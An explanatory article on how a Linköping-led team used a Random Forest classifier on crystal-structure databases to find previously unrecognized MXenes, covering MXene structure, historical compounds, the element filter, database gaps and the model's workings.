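# How Linköping University's AI search found 33 unrecognized MXenes in old materials databases

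## What MXenes are and why some went unrecognized

MXenes (pronounced like the name "Maxine") are materials made of sheets a few atoms thick, in which a metal bonds to carbon or nitrogen and other atoms cover both faces. Researchers study them for batteries, catalysts and shielding against electromagnetic interference. The family was named only in 2011. A team led from Linköping University in Sweden, with colleagues in Estonia and Finland, used machine learning to search databases of crystal structures for older compounds that other chemists had made but the field had not recognized as MXenes. *Science* published the work online on 29 October 2026. The team identified 33 such compounds and then made 11 new MXenes in the laboratory, according to the university's announcement of the paper, *Hidden and forgotten 2D materials are discovered with AI* (2026). In their August 2026 preprint, *Data-driven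 discovery and rapid, direct synthesis of MXenes*, Saffar Shamshirgar, Portugal and colleagues had counted 38.

Either number is large for this field. In *Direct synthesis and chemical vapor deposition of 2D carbide and nitride MXenes*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) put the number of known MXene structures at about a hundred, eleven years after the first.

### The sheet and the stack

The thinnest MXene sheet has a single layer of carbon or nitrogen atoms, the X of the name, in the middle and a layer of metal atoms, M, on either side. Six metal atoms surround each X atom at the corners of an octahedron. These three layers form the M₂X core. A surface layer, T (for "termination"), covers the metal on each side and may be oxygen, fluorine, chlorine or another atom or group that bonds to the metal. The full order is T, M, X, M, T. Each layer has the same number of atoms, which gives the formula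 M₂XT₂.

Thicker sheets have more alternating layers of metal and carbon. *Theoretical Prediction of Superconducting 2D Hydrogenated Janus V2CSH and Nb2CSH MXenes* (2026) gives the general formula as Mₙ₊₁XₙTₓ, where M is an early transition metal such as titanium or niobium. The subscript x is used because the amount and kind of surface atoms (T) vary with the preparation. The Linköping search included only the thinnest sheets (n = 1) with surfaces fully covered by T atoms, which have the formula M₂XT₂.

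In 2011 researchers at Drexel University made the first MXene, sheets of Ti₃C₂, by removing the aluminium from Ti₃AlC₂, a compound of titanium, aluminium and carbon. Ti₃AlC₂ is a MAX phase, a type of crystal in which layers of an element A, such as aluminium or silicon, alternate with slabs of M and X (here titanium and carbon). The name "MXene" drops the A and takes its ending from graphene. Most MXenes are still made this way. Chemists make the MAX phase at high temperature and then etch out the A atoms, usually with a solution that contains hydrofluoric acid and sometimes with a molten salt. Etching exposes the metal, which immediately bonds with atoms or groups of atoms from the surrounding liquid. Hydrofluoric acid leaves a random mixture of oxygen, hydroxyl groups and fluorine on both faces of each sheet. In the University of Chicago's *Research unveils new way to make futuristic 2D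 materials*, Robert Klie, a physicist who worked on an alternative method, compared the procedure to carving a book out of a block of wood.

After etching, the sheets are still stacked, and the crystal is called a multilayer MXene. Separating it into individual sheets is called delamination. Wang and colleagues delaminated Ti₂CCl₂ by treating the stack with butyllithium, which pushes lithium ions between the sheets, and then shaking it in a polar solvent. The spacing from one sheet to the next grew from 8.70 to 12.54 ångströms (an ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre), and the sheets went into suspension.

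For their search, Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues defined a multilayer MXene as a layered compound of three elements in which T atoms cap M₂X slabs, such that delamination would yield M₂XT₂ sheets. The definition is based on structure, so a compound can qualify however it was made and even if nobody has separated its sheets. It also allows more elements than the usual formula, because M may be a lanthanide or an actinide, and X may be a light element other than carbon or nitrogen.

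### How a text file describes a stack

A computer can check a definition based on structure because crystallographers record structures in a standard text file, the crystallographic information file (CIF). It lists the dimensions of the unit cell, the space group and the positions of the atoms. A layered crystal is like a stack of identical sheets of patterned wrapping paper. The unit cell is the smallest block that would rebuild the whole stack if copied sideways and upwards. The space group is the full set of turns, reflections and shifts that leave the pattern unchanged. The thin space between sheets represents the van der Waals gap, across which only weak forces hold the crystal together.

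Druffel, Lanetti and colleagues (2019), in *Synthesis and Electronic Structure of a Crystalline Stack of MXene Sheets*, published data of exactly this kind for Y₂CF₂, a green crystal of yttrium, carbon and fluorine. The space group is P-3m1. The cell measures 3.665 Å along each edge within the sheet and 6.297 Å in the stacking direction. Three atoms complete the description: carbon at (0, 0, 0), yttrium at (1/3, 2/3, 0.2145) and fluorine at (1/3, 2/3, 0.6031), where each number is a fraction of the corresponding edge. One of the moves in P-3m1 carries every atom through the carbon to the opposite side, turning (x, y, z) into (−x, −y, −z), and this supplies the second yttrium and the second fluorine. Multiplying the heights by 6.297 Å then gives the order of the layers above a carbon layer:

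| Layer | Height (fraction of the cell) | Height (Å) |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 0 | 0 |
| Yttrium | 0.2145 | 1.35 |
| Fluorine | 0.3969 | 2.50 |
| Fluorine of the next sheet | 0.6031 | 3.80 |
| Yttrium of the next sheet | 0.7855 | 4.95 |
| Carbon of the next sheet | 1 | 6.30 |

The same distances repeat in reverse below the carbon, so the sheet's layers are fluorine, yttrium, carbon, yttrium and fluorine. A vertical gap of 1.30 Å separates it from the next sheet. The numbers include no labels for sheets or gaps, so anyone who wants to know whether the crystal is a stack has to work it out from the positions, as above.

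The space group alone does not show whether a material is a MXene, partly because identical sheets can stack in different ways. They may sit directly above one another or shift sideways from layer to layer, which changes the symmetry. Among the example multilayer MXenes that Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues collected, the most common space groups were P6₃/mmc, P-3m1 and R-3m.

The gaps between sheets also differ in bonding as well as width. Druffel and colleagues compared Y₂CF₂ with its chlorine counterpart, Y₂CCl₂, which has the same type of structure. In the chloride, each chlorine atom sits 2.755 Å from the yttrium atoms of its own sheet and 4.770 Å from the nearest yttrium in the opposite sheet. The second distance is much too long for a bond, so only van der Waals forces act between sheets. In the fluoride, the two distances are 2.408 and 2.447 Å, and fluorine bonds about as strongly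 across the gap as within the sheet. Pulling the sheets apart takes a calculated 0.90 joules per square metre in the fluoride, compared with 0.14 in the chloride and 0.34 in graphite. Druffel and colleagues therefore called Y₂CF₂ a stack of "MXene-like" sheets, although Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues count it as a known MXene and use the term "van der Waals gap" for fluorides as well.

### Zr₂CCl₂, made in 1986 and called an MXene in 2023

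John Corbett's group at Iowa State University reported Zr₂CCl₂ in *Inorganic Chemistry* in 1986. According to Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues, the group made it by reacting the ingredients in the right proportions at 750 to 1000 °C. Corbett's group described the compound as one of several "double-metal-layered" chloride carbides and nitrides of scandium, yttrium and zirconium, and wrote the formula with chlorine before carbon, as M₂Cl₂C.

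The Iowa State chemists knew the order of the layers. In *Photoelectron and extended-Hueckel study of the double-metal-layered zirconium monochloride*, published the same year, they wrote the stacking as Ab(c)aB. The capitals are chlorine layers, the letter in parentheses is the carbon layer, and the other lowercase letters are metal layers. The choice of A, B or C marks each layer's sideways position. The order is therefore chlorine, metal, carbon, metal, chlorine, or T, M, X, M, T in the notation introduced 25 years later.

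The Iowa State chemists were interested in how the structure related to those of other compounds. They treated Zr₂Cl₂C as the product of inserting carbon into a rearranged version of zirconium monochloride, ZrCl, which has double layers of metal between layers of chlorine. They then compared the layered compound with clusters, small groups of six zirconium atoms that enclose a single carbon atom, and calculated how the bonding changes when such clusters merge into a continuous sheet. Hwu, the first author of the 1986 paper, had similarly arranged the scandium compounds in a series in *Synthesis and characterization of new reduced scandium chlorides stabilized by interstitial atoms* (1985). The series begins with isolated six-atom clusters, continues through single and double chains, and ends with the double metal sheets of Sc₂Cl₂C. Corbett (1992), in *Coordination chemistry in the solid state*,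 later described the wider programme and reported that about 24 kinds of atom can occupy the centre of such a cluster, each making further compounds possible.

A MXene chemist would call Zr₂CCl₂ a carbide with chlorine on its surface, but Corbett's group saw it as a chloride with carbon inside. Even the symbol X had a different meaning, since it is the halogen in Corbett's cluster formula M₆X₁₂ and the carbon or nitrogen in "MXene". Some related compounds appeared under formulas that hide the 2:1:2 ratio. *Interstitial and intercalation chemistry of the double-metal-layered yttrium monochloride*, from 1983, lists one as ScClC₀.₅, which has to be doubled to give Sc₂CCl₂. And in 1986 there was no family of two-dimensional carbides to which anyone could have assigned these crystals. Even graphene came almost twenty years later, going by the date in Penn Engineering's *Understanding Order to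 Disorder at the Atomic Scale Opens Possibilities* (2025).

The compound drew attention again when Dmitri Talapin's group at the University of Chicago tried to make MXenes without etching. The group found what Talapin later called a "forgotten paper" by Corbett and adapted its chemistry from zirconium to titanium, the metal in the most common MXenes. Wang and colleagues reported the result in *Science* in 2023. They heated titanium, graphite and titanium chloride together and obtained Ti₂CCl₂, which other chemists had already made by etching a MAX phase. Its unit cell dimensions were close to those of the etched material. The directly made crystals had more regular surfaces, with a titanium-to-chlorine ratio very near 1:1, while etched ones often have only 1.5 to 1.7 chlorine atoms for every two of titanium.

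I think this comparison did more than any argument about words to loosen the tie between MXenes and etching.

 If a furnace and an etching bath yield the same crystal, the route cannot be what makes it an MXene.

Wang and colleagues then grew Zr₂CCl₂ by chemical vapour deposition, in which gases react on a hot surface and leave a solid behind. They exposed zirconium foil to methane and zirconium chloride vapour at 975 °C, and the compound covered the foil in upright sheets. They called it an MXene, noted that nobody had made it from a MAX phase, and credited Corbett's group with the earlier synthesis of zirconium carbide halides. The term is still not used consistently. In its account of Talapin's later work, the University of Chicago describes Corbett's compound as structurally similar to MXene, treating the two as different materials.

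### Sulfur and selenium

Nb₂CS₂, with sulfur on the surface, has a similar history. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues trace it to 1992, when Boller and Hiebl made it by a topochemical reaction, which changes a crystal's composition but keeps its framework. In 2020 Talapin's group reached the same composition by replacing the surface atoms of an existing MXene. Meanwhile, the compound had also been classified under another name. In *Extending Transition-Metal Carbo-Chalcogenides to Tellurium with Nb2CTe2*, Kushnir, Baranov and colleagues (2026) place it among the "transition-metal carbo-chalcogenides", which they regard as a distinct class that bridges MXenes and another group of layered materials, the metal dichalcogenides.

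Even specialists appear to have missed an earlier report of Ta₂CSe₂, a compound of tantalum, carbon and selenium. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues credit Boller with making it in 1993. In *Two-Dimensional Tantalum Carbo-Selenide for Hydrogen Evolution*, Loni, Majed and colleagues (2025) made the stacked crystal, separated it into sheets, and counted selenium versions among the carbo-chalcogenides that nobody had yet synthesized or reported. Loni's co-authors included Michael Naguib, the first author of the 2011 paper that introduced MXenes, and Per Persson of Linköping, who later joined the database search. Boller's title mentions reaction paths in powder metallurgy and "sulphide carbides" but not selenium, so a search of titles for selenium would have missed the paper.

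Professor Johanna Rosén, who leads the Linköping group, said in the university's announcement that researchers sometimes "reinvent the wheel" and then learn that someone in Germany, for example, had made the discovery in the 1970s. Researchers had found Zr₂CCl₂, Nb₂CS₂ and Ta₂CSe₂ separately, through a chance reading or a new synthesis. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues asked how many more such compounds chemists had already made and left unrecognized in the literature and databases.

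## Collecting candidates from two crystal-structure databases

To look for more such compounds, Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues took crystal structures from two free public databases, the Materials Project and the Open Quantum Materials Database (OQMD). They kept only compounds of three elements in the ratio 2:1:2, with each element drawn from a fixed list. Merging the results left 541 candidates. This figure and the element lists below come from the August preprint.

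At this stage the search used formulas and structure files, not the text of old papers, so it could find compounds that had been reported under other names. The first report of Gd₂CF₂, for example, is a 1991 paper in German whose title translates as "The first gadolinium carbide fluoride". Few people looking for MXenes would have searched for those words, but the compound's structure file has the same format as any other. The team consulted the literature only after the classifier had scored the candidates.

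### Measured crystals and calculated ones

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory launched the Materials Project in 2011, and Berkeley Lab (2026) reports more than 650,000 registered users. *Accelerated data-driven materials science with the Materials Project* (Horton, Huck and colleagues, 2025) gives a count of 178,627 materials. The total had passed 200,000 by late 2025, according to *A Practitioner's Guide to Materials Theory and Computation* (2026). OQMD is several times larger, and *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025) lists it at 1,317,811 materials.

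Most of the measured structures in both databases come from a third collection, the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), which the German institute FIZ Karlsruhe maintains and licenses to users. Its editors extract structures from journal articles dating back to 1913. A typical entry gives the compound's name and formula, the unit cell, the space group, the position of every atom, how fully atoms occupy each position, and the paper that reported the structure. FIZ Karlsruhe's *About ICSD* lists 327,833 entries in release 2025.2. Atom positions are fully determined for 265,181 of them. For another 27,431, the original paper named only a known structure type, and the positions are derived from existing data on that type. The remaining 35,221 are theoretical structures from published calculations.

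The Materials Project and OQMD run each structure from these records through density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical method for computing a crystal's energy and properties. The calculation includes a step called relaxation, which adjusts the unit cell and atom positions until no small change would lower the energy further. A file from either database therefore usually describes a calculated version of the crystal rather than the measured one. The difference can be small. For Y₂CF₂, the Linköping team calculated a cell length of 6.35 Å in the stacking direction and measured 6.29 Å on its sample.

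An entry in the Materials Project has an identifier such as mp-149, the relaxed structure, and whatever properties the project has calculated. Horton and colleagues count 70,451 entries with electronic band structures but only 12,128 with elastic constants. The MXene search needed only the formula and the structure, so missing properties did not affect it.

Both databases also contain crystals that nobody has made. OQMD's builders produce them by "decoration", which means putting other elements in the positions of a common structure type. Starting from Y₂CF₂, for instance, one could replace yttrium with lutetium and fluorine with bromine, relax the result, and store it as Lu₂CBr₂. *Exploring the high-pressure materials genome* (2018) describes OQMD's decorations as covering all the elements of the periodic table. The Materials Project has added likely substitutions of its own and imports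 structures from GNoME, Google DeepMind's collection of AI-predicted crystals. Its changelog, *Database Versions*, gives a total of 117,000 GNoME structures after the April 2026 release.

Many computed entries are known structure types with different elements substituted in. *A Comprehensive Survey of Crystal Structural Prototypes* (2026) points out that the number of entries in a structural family therefore partly reflects which types the database builders chose for these substitutions. The 541 candidates include some compounds made in laboratories long ago and others that exist only as calculations. Telling them apart took a separate step, which began with the databases' experimental tags.

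The two databases also overlap, because both draw on ICSD, so anyone who combines them has to decide when two entries are the same compound. *Decoratypes* (2025), which merged data from the Materials Project, OQMD and ICSD for a different purpose, gives one workable rule. It treated entries as duplicates if they had the same elements and the same type of symmetry and occupied positions. It kept the ICSD version, or the most stable Materials Project version if ICSD had none. That left 38,049 compounds, all reported as synthesized. The main text of the Linköping preprint gives the merged total of 541 without a rule for duplicates, so some formulas may be counted more than once.

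### The chemical filter

The filter had two parts, the ratio and the element lists. Every fully covered M₂XT₂ sheet has the ratio 2:1:2, which a program can check from the formula alone. Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues chose the elements to be chemically close to those in known multilayer MXenes:

| Position | Elements allowed | Number |
|---|---|---|
| M (metal) | 13 transition metals (Sc, Ti, V, Cr, Mn, Co, Y, Zr, Nb, Mo, Hf, Ta, W); the 15 lanthanides from La to Lu; the actinides Th, U and Pu; Sb and Bi | 33 |
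| X (core) | C, N, O, P, S, B | 6 |
| T (surface) | O, S, Se, Te, N, F, Cl, Br, I | 9 |

There are 33 × 6 × 9 = 1,782 ways to assign one element to each position. Nitrogen, oxygen and sulfur are on both the X and the T lists, so 33 × 3 = 99 of these assignments contain only two elements. Removing them leaves 1,683 possible three-element formulas of the type M₂XT₂, of which the 541 candidates can cover at most 32 per cent. The true share may be lower, because some candidates may be repeats and because the filter accepted the 2:1:2 ratio with the three elements in any order.

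Because the filter allows the elements in any order, the search does not depend on how chemists write their formulas. It accepts both M₂CCl₂ and the Iowa State group's M₂Cl₂C, as well as ScClC₀.₅ once a program has converted it to whole numbers. However, the filter does not require the single atom to be the core element. Taken literally, the rule also admits compounds with one metal atom for every two atoms of each of the other elements, which the classifier had to remove because they cannot be M₂XT₂ sheets.

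Three elements are on both lists, which creates a further ambiguity. In 1966, Benz and Zachariasen described a compound of thorium, nitrogen and oxygen as Th₂N₂O. The preprint lists it as Th₂ON₂, with oxygen in the core and nitrogen on the surface, but the element lists would equally allow the reverse. Only the atom positions can show which element lies between the metal layers. The ratio of one oxygen atom to two nitrogen atoms suggests that oxygen is in the core, since an M₂XT₂ sheet has only one core atom, but this assumes that the crystal is a stack of such sheets.

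The formulas in the largest group on the preprint's final list have the same reversed order. For example, the compound that chemists have long written as Ce₂O₂S appears there as Ce₂SO₂, with sulfur as X and oxygen as T.

### What the element lists let in and kept out

*Fundamentals of MXene synthesis* (2022) gives the usual definition of MXenes as two-dimensional transition metal carbides, nitrides and carbonitrides (which contain both carbon and nitrogen). The Linköping filter also allowed sulfur, phosphorus, oxygen and boron in the core. Of the 38 previously unrecognized compounds in the preprint, 20 have sulfur as X, six have phosphorus, one has oxygen and none has boron. A filter limited to carbon and nitrogen would have kept only the other 11, nine with carbon and two with nitrogen. The number of forgotten MXenes the search found therefore depends heavily on whether the definition is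 extended to compounds with a sulfur core.

The long list of metals also mattered, because the 38 compounds contain 20 metals, and according to Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues, 16 of these do not occur in any MXene that researchers had reported making. Fourteen of the 16 are lanthanides, and the others are thorium and uranium. A search restricted to the early transition metals of the usual definition would have missed all 16. Bismuth and antimony are odd choices, because the preprint's definition of M covers only transition metals, lanthanides and actinides, and they are none of these.

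The filter could find only compounds whose elements were on its lists. Iron, nickel and copper are not on the metal list. Hydrogen is not on the surface (T) list, so the filter could not pick up sheets covered with hydroxyl groups, although these are common on etched MXenes. The clearest case is arsenic. For U₂PN₂ and U₂SN₂, the preprint cites a 1969 paper by Benz and Zachariasen, whose title refers to the structures of "U₂N₂X" compounds where X is phosphorus, sulfur, arsenic or selenium. The phosphorus and sulfur versions are on the Linköping list. The arsenic version came from the same laboratory work, but the filter could not admit it because arsenic is on neither the X list nor the T list.

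The ratio also excludes most of the MXenes that researchers work with. It excludes the first MXene, Ti₃C₂, whose formula when fully covered is Ti₃C₂T₂, a ratio of 3:2:2, and it excludes every thicker sheet. It also excludes sheets with incomplete surfaces, such as etched titanium carbide with 1.6 chlorine atoms for every two titanium atoms. The limit of three elements rules out carbonitrides, sheets that contain two metals, and the mixed oxygen and fluorine surfaces that hydrofluoric acid produces.

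These losses are reasonable for a first search. Recently made MXenes with mixed surfaces are already known as MXenes, and the aim was to find compounds that nobody had recognized. Missing old compounds with thicker sheets is more serious, since a chemist could have made one in the 1980s, just as Corbett's group made Zr₂CCl₂. The 541 candidates don't show how many of those exist. A second search with the ratio 3:2:2 would need new training examples but no new kind of data.

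### Compounds the databases do not hold

Even a perfect filter can find only compounds that someone has entered in a database. ICSD accepts a structure only if its composition is fully specified and its atom positions are either determined or derivable from a known structure type. A new compound reported with a chemical analysis and an unexplained diffraction pattern does not qualify. Horton and colleagues note that text mining, in which programs extract information from published papers, has found compositions that ICSD does not record. Nobody has measured how many MXene-like compounds are missing.

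ICSD also generally contains no polytypes (crystals that differ only in how identical layers stack) and no structures from thin films, according to FIZ Karlsruhe. The lack of polytypes matters for MXenes because a multilayer MXene consists of identical sheets that can stack in several ways. The 1995 source paper for Y₂CBr₂ has polytypism in its title, describes two stacking forms, and gives the formula as Y₂Br₂C₁₋ₓ to show that some carbon positions are empty.

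Empty or shared positions also cause trouble for DFT calculations, which need a definite atom at each position. OQMD therefore takes only ordered compounds from ICSD. The Materials Project can add a disordered compound after someone constructs an ordered stand-in, but Horton and colleagues warn that there is more than one way to choose the stand-in and that the choice may lose important details. A carbon-poor crystal enters the database with the ideal 2:1:2 ratio, and so passes the filter, only if its stand-in has a carbon atom in every carbon position. Whether it becomes a candidate can thus depend on a choice that a database builder made for other reasons.

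Search results also depend on the date. In its November 2023 release, the Materials Project temporarily withdrew every compound containing ytterbium because a flaw in the calculations gave wrong energies. It added 1,073 recalculated ytterbium materials in February 2025. Yb₂SO₂ is among the 38 compounds in the preprint, and a search of the Materials Project alone between those dates could have missed it. Using two databases gives some protection against temporary gaps, but much less against gaps in ICSD, the source of most measured structures in both.

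Finally, a compound may be in the databases with the wrong structure. Twelve of the 38 trace back to one 1958 paper, in which Eick reported the preparation and lattice parameters of rare-earth compounds with oxygen and sulfur. Lattice parameters give the size of the unit cell but not the positions of its atoms. Zachariasen had published the structures of the cerium and lanthanum members of the series in 1949, and a database entry for another member could use the same atomic positions. This is usually a safe assumption for closely related elements. If it is wrong, the classifier would receive a layered structure that the real crystal does not have.

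The opposite error, missing a light atom, would hide a MXene. Crystallographers usually locate atoms with X-rays, which scatter from electrons, so a carbon atom, with 6 electrons, is hard to detect beside a lutetium atom, with 71. Schleid and Meyer reported Lu₂Cl₂C in 1987 as lutetium monochloride "stabilized" by carbon. A chemist who overlooked the carbon would have recorded the crystal as LuCl, a compound of two elements, and the filter would have discarded it at the first step.

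## Training a classifier to recognize the MXene structure

The chemical filter left 541 candidates with the right ratio of elements, but a crystal can have that ratio without containing any M₂XT₂ sheets. To find the candidates with these sheets, Saffar Shamshirgar and colleagues trained a classifier on structures they had already labelled. The classifier gave each candidate a score from 0 to 1, the model probability, for being a multilayer MXene. A cut-off of 0.8 left 270 candidates. All the figures for the search come from the August preprint.

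The team trained the classifier by conventional supervised learning. People supply examples with the right answers, an algorithm adjusts a model until its output matches those answers, and the model then handles new cases. This classifier takes a row of numbers for each crystal and returns one number. Linköping University calls the method "AI", but it was not a language model. A photo caption in the university's announcement also credits supercomputers, which the team probably needed for its DFT calculations, since an ordinary laptop can train this kind of model on a thousand examples in seconds.

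### The labelled examples

Half of the 1,050 structures in the training set were multilayer MXenes. The other half were crystals of other kinds, which the team chose to cover a mixture of symmetries.

The mixture matters because a classifier uses whatever differences separate the two groups, intended or not. Crystallographers number the 230 space groups, and the three most common among the MXene examples are 164 (P-3m1), 166 (R-3m) and 194 (P6₃/mmc). Numbers from 195 upwards are all cubic. If every counterexample had been cubic, the classifier could have sorted nearly the whole training set correctly by checking whether the number was below 195, without using the layers. Such a model would accept almost any hexagonal candidate.

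Counterexamples with mixed symmetry prevent the classifier from using this shortcut only if many of them share the MXenes' space groups. Cadmium iodide would be a useful counterexample because it is a layered crystal in P-3m1, but its sheets have three atomic layers, while an M₂XT₂ sheet has five. Hexagonal 2:1:2 compounds with a different arrangement of atoms would be even better, because the classifier has to reject such compounds among the candidates. The preprint's main text does not list the counterexamples, so it is unclear how many were this difficult.

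Training on equal numbers of MXenes and non-MXenes also keeps the model from scoring well by rejecting everything. If only one example in twenty were a MXene, a model that did this would be right 95 per cent of the time. With a balanced set it would be right only half the time, so the training algorithm has to find a better rule.

### From a structure file to a row of numbers

Structure files are awkward input for most classifiers because they differ in how many atoms they list, and two chemists can describe the same crystal with different unit cells. The team therefore converted each structure file (CIF) into descriptors, numbers that summarize the crystal's symmetry, pair distances, density and structural heterogeneity in a fixed format. The preprint does not name the software used, but matminer, an open-source library that computes such numbers for machine learning, includes descriptors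 with very similar names. Its definitions give a good idea of what the team's descriptors measure.

Symmetry descriptors are the simplest. Matminer's *featurizer summary* gives the space group number and the crystal system (cubic or hexagonal, for example) as typical ones.

The radial distribution function, a common summary of pair distances, counts the pairs of atoms at each distance. In Y₂CF₂, an yttrium atom is only 0.04 Å further from the fluorine of the next sheet than from the fluorine of its own. If a program groups distances in steps of 0.1 Å, both fall into the same group, and the count doesn't show that one of them spans the gap between sheets. In the chloride, Y₂CCl₂, the difference is about 2 Å and easy to detect. The small difference in Y₂CF₂ may partly explain why it scored only 0.860, although it is a known MXene.

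Distances also depend on the size of the atoms. One of matminer's descriptors allows for this by dividing each distance by the sum of the two atoms' radii:

f = r₁₂ / (r₁ + r₂)

Two atoms that just touch have a value of about 1, whatever elements they are, so crystals with large atoms can be compared to crystals with small ones.

Two compounds the team later made, Ho₂CF₂ and Ho₂CBr₂, show why density alone is a poor guide. Both contain holmium and carbon, and their layers come in the same order, with one sheet per unit cell. Each cell holds five atoms. Its base is a rhombus with sides of length a, and its height is c, so its volume is (√3/2)a²c.

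| | Ho₂CF₂ | Ho₂CBr₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Edge within the sheet, a (Å) | 3.64 | 3.72 |
| Height, c (Å) | 6.32 | 9.76 |
| Van der Waals gap (Å) | 1.44 | 3.22 |
| Thickness of the sheet (Å) | 4.88 | 6.54 |
| Volume of the cell (Å³) | 72.5 | 117.0 |
| Volume per atom (Å³) | 14.5 | 23.4 |
| Density (g/cm³) | 8.7 | 7.1 |

Replacing fluorine with bromine hardly changes the width of the unit cell but makes it 54 per cent taller. About half of the extra height comes from a wider gap between sheets, and the rest from a thicker sheet. The volume per atom rises by 61 per cent, but the mass density falls by only 18 per cent because a bromine atom weighs about four times as much as a fluorine atom. A rule that MXenes take up less than 20 Å³ per atom would include the fluoride and exclude the bromide, although both have the same pattern of layers. A useful classifier has to allow for more than one typical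 density and combine density with other descriptors.

Structural heterogeneity measures how much the surroundings vary from atom to atom. Matminer assigns each atom a cell, the region of space closer to that atom than to any other. One of its heterogeneity descriptors is the average deviation of the cell volumes from their mean, divided by the mean. For five atoms with cells of 8, 16, 16, 20 and 20 Å³, the mean is 16, the average deviation is 3.2 and the descriptor is 0.2. Other descriptors measure the spread in bond lengths in a similar way. In a multilayer MXene, metal atoms closely surround the carbon atoms, while the cells of the surface atoms extend halfway across the gap between layers. The spread in cell volumes should therefore be fairly large, and larger in the bromide than in the fluoride.

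Descriptors like these mainly capture geometry and little about chemistry. For example, the layers of the mineral tetradymite, Bi₂Te₂S, run tellurium, bismuth, sulfur, bismuth, tellurium, with a van der Waals gap between sheets, and all three elements are on the team's lists for the right positions. A classifier trained on geometry should score it highly, although the team's definition excludes bismuth. Any chemical restriction has to come from the filter before the classifier or from people who examine the results.

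### The four models

The team compared four kinds of model and chose a Random Forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, for the search. They also tested a support vector machine, which treats each crystal as a point in a space with one dimension per descriptor and finds the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two groups. Another candidate was a multilayer perceptron, a basic neural network that computes weighted sums of the descriptors, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and repeats this over several layers. The last was a simplified graph model. Graph models represent atoms as points with lines to their neighbours and combine information along those lines to describe the crystal.

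The preprint's main text gives no accuracy figures and leaves the details of the comparison to the supplement, but there are good general reasons for choosing a tree-based model. A thousand examples is a small training set for a neural network, and graph models usually need even more data. The descriptors also have different units. A decision tree compares one descriptor at a time with a fixed value, so it doesn't matter whether that descriptor is an angle, a volume or a count. A support vector machine or a perceptron combines descriptors numerically, so they need a common scale first. The space group number is especially awkward for such models because it is a label, and the difference between 164 and 166 doesn't measure anything. A tree can pick out group 164 with two tests (above 163, below 165).

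Histogram-based gradient boosting would have been worth including as a fifth option. *Ensembles*, part of the guide to the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes it as a competitive alternative to Random Forests. Like Random Forests, it uses decision trees, but it grows small ones in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The guide recommends trying both methods on the problem at hand.

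A high accuracy figure would also need careful interpretation. If the team held back a fifth of its examples, 210 structures, and the classifier got every one right, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.4 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The choice of which structures to hold back matters more. Many MXene examples probably differ from one another by a single element, so a random division could make the test easy by putting Y₂CCl₂ in the training part and the similar Sc₂CCl₂ in the test part. Holding back every compound with a given metal or core element would make the test harder and closer to the real task. Of the 38 unrecognized compounds in the preprint, 27 have a core of sulfur, phosphorus or oxygen. If the training examples were mostly carbides and nitrides, these 27 would differ from them more than any randomly chosen test structure would.

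### How a Random Forest works

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests. A made-up tree for this task might first test whether the space group number is at least 164 and then whether the volume per atom is below 20 Å³. Each answer leads down a different branch, and each branch ends in a leaf labelled "MXene" or "other". Ho₂CF₂ and Ho₂CBr₂ would take different branches at the second test, but further tests could still lead both to leaves labelled "MXene". A tree can therefore recognize a group that has several typical densities.

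To build a tree, the algorithm tries many tests on the training examples and keeps the one that best separates the two groups. It then does the same within each resulting subset, often until every leaf contains examples of only one kind. A tree grown this far classifies its own training examples perfectly but does less well on new cases, because the last few tests often reflect chance patterns in the training data.

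A Random Forest averages many such trees, and Scikit-learn describes two ways of making them differ. First, the program draws a separate random sample from the training set for each tree, putting each structure back after drawing it, so some structures turn up two or three times and others never. With 1,050 draws from 1,050 structures, a sample includes about 664 different structures (63 per cent) on average and leaves out 386 (37 per cent). Second, at each test, the algorithm considers only a random few of the descriptors, commonly the square root of the total, so with 25 descriptors it would consider five. This stops one strong descriptor, such as the space group, from dominating every tree.

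The averaging works because the trees make different mistakes. Suppose three trees are each right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. All three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2 per cent of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4 per cent, so the majority is right in 89.6 per cent. Real trees share much of their training data, so their mistakes overlap and the gain is smaller. According to scikit-learn, adding trees beyond a certain number brings little improvement.

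Each training structure is left out of the samples used to train about 37 per cent of the trees. Running it through only those trees gives a fair test without setting any data aside. The result is called the out-of-bag estimate.

A forest also gives a rough ranking of the descriptors, based on how well the tests on each one separate the two groups. According to scikit-learn's documentation, the usual ranking reflects the training data, so it may not show which descriptors matter for new cases, and it favours descriptors with many different values. In a search like this one, it would tend to understate the importance of symmetry, which takes only a limited set of values, compared with density, which differs for almost every crystal.

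### Why the forest probably had 500 trees

The preprint lists model probabilities for 50 compounds, and every one is a multiple of 0.002. A forest of 500 trees would produce this pattern if each tree cast one vote, since 1/500 is 0.002. The number of trees is inferred from the scores, but coincidence is very unlikely, because if the third decimal could be any digit, the chance of all 50 being even would be about one in a quadrillion. If the forest did have 500 trees, 430 of them classified Y₂CF₂ as a MXene, and a candidate needed 400 votes to reach the cut-off.

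Scikit-learn's version of the method averages the trees' probabilities instead of counting votes, but the result is usually the same. By default in *sklearn.ensemble*, trees grow until each leaf contains only one kind of example, so each tree's probability is either 0 or 1. Averaging the scores of several smaller forests, such as five forests of 100 trees, could also explain the pattern.

The pattern also suggests that nobody recalibrated the scores, so the published probabilities appear to be plain shares of the trees' votes. Recalibration adjusts a model's raw output so that, for instance, 80 per cent of the cases with a score of 0.8 are positive, and it would normally leave irregular decimals.

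### Where 525 MXene examples could have come from

Most of the 525 positive examples were almost certainly calculated structures, because chemists had made far fewer suitable compounds. In *Synthesis of Three Isoelemental MXenes and Their Structure−Property Relationships*, Downes, Shuck and colleagues (2024) counted nearly 50 unique MXenes made since 2011, excluding solid solutions and differences in surface atoms. Many of those have thicker sheets than M₂XT₂. Counting each kind of surface separately would still leave the total far below 525.

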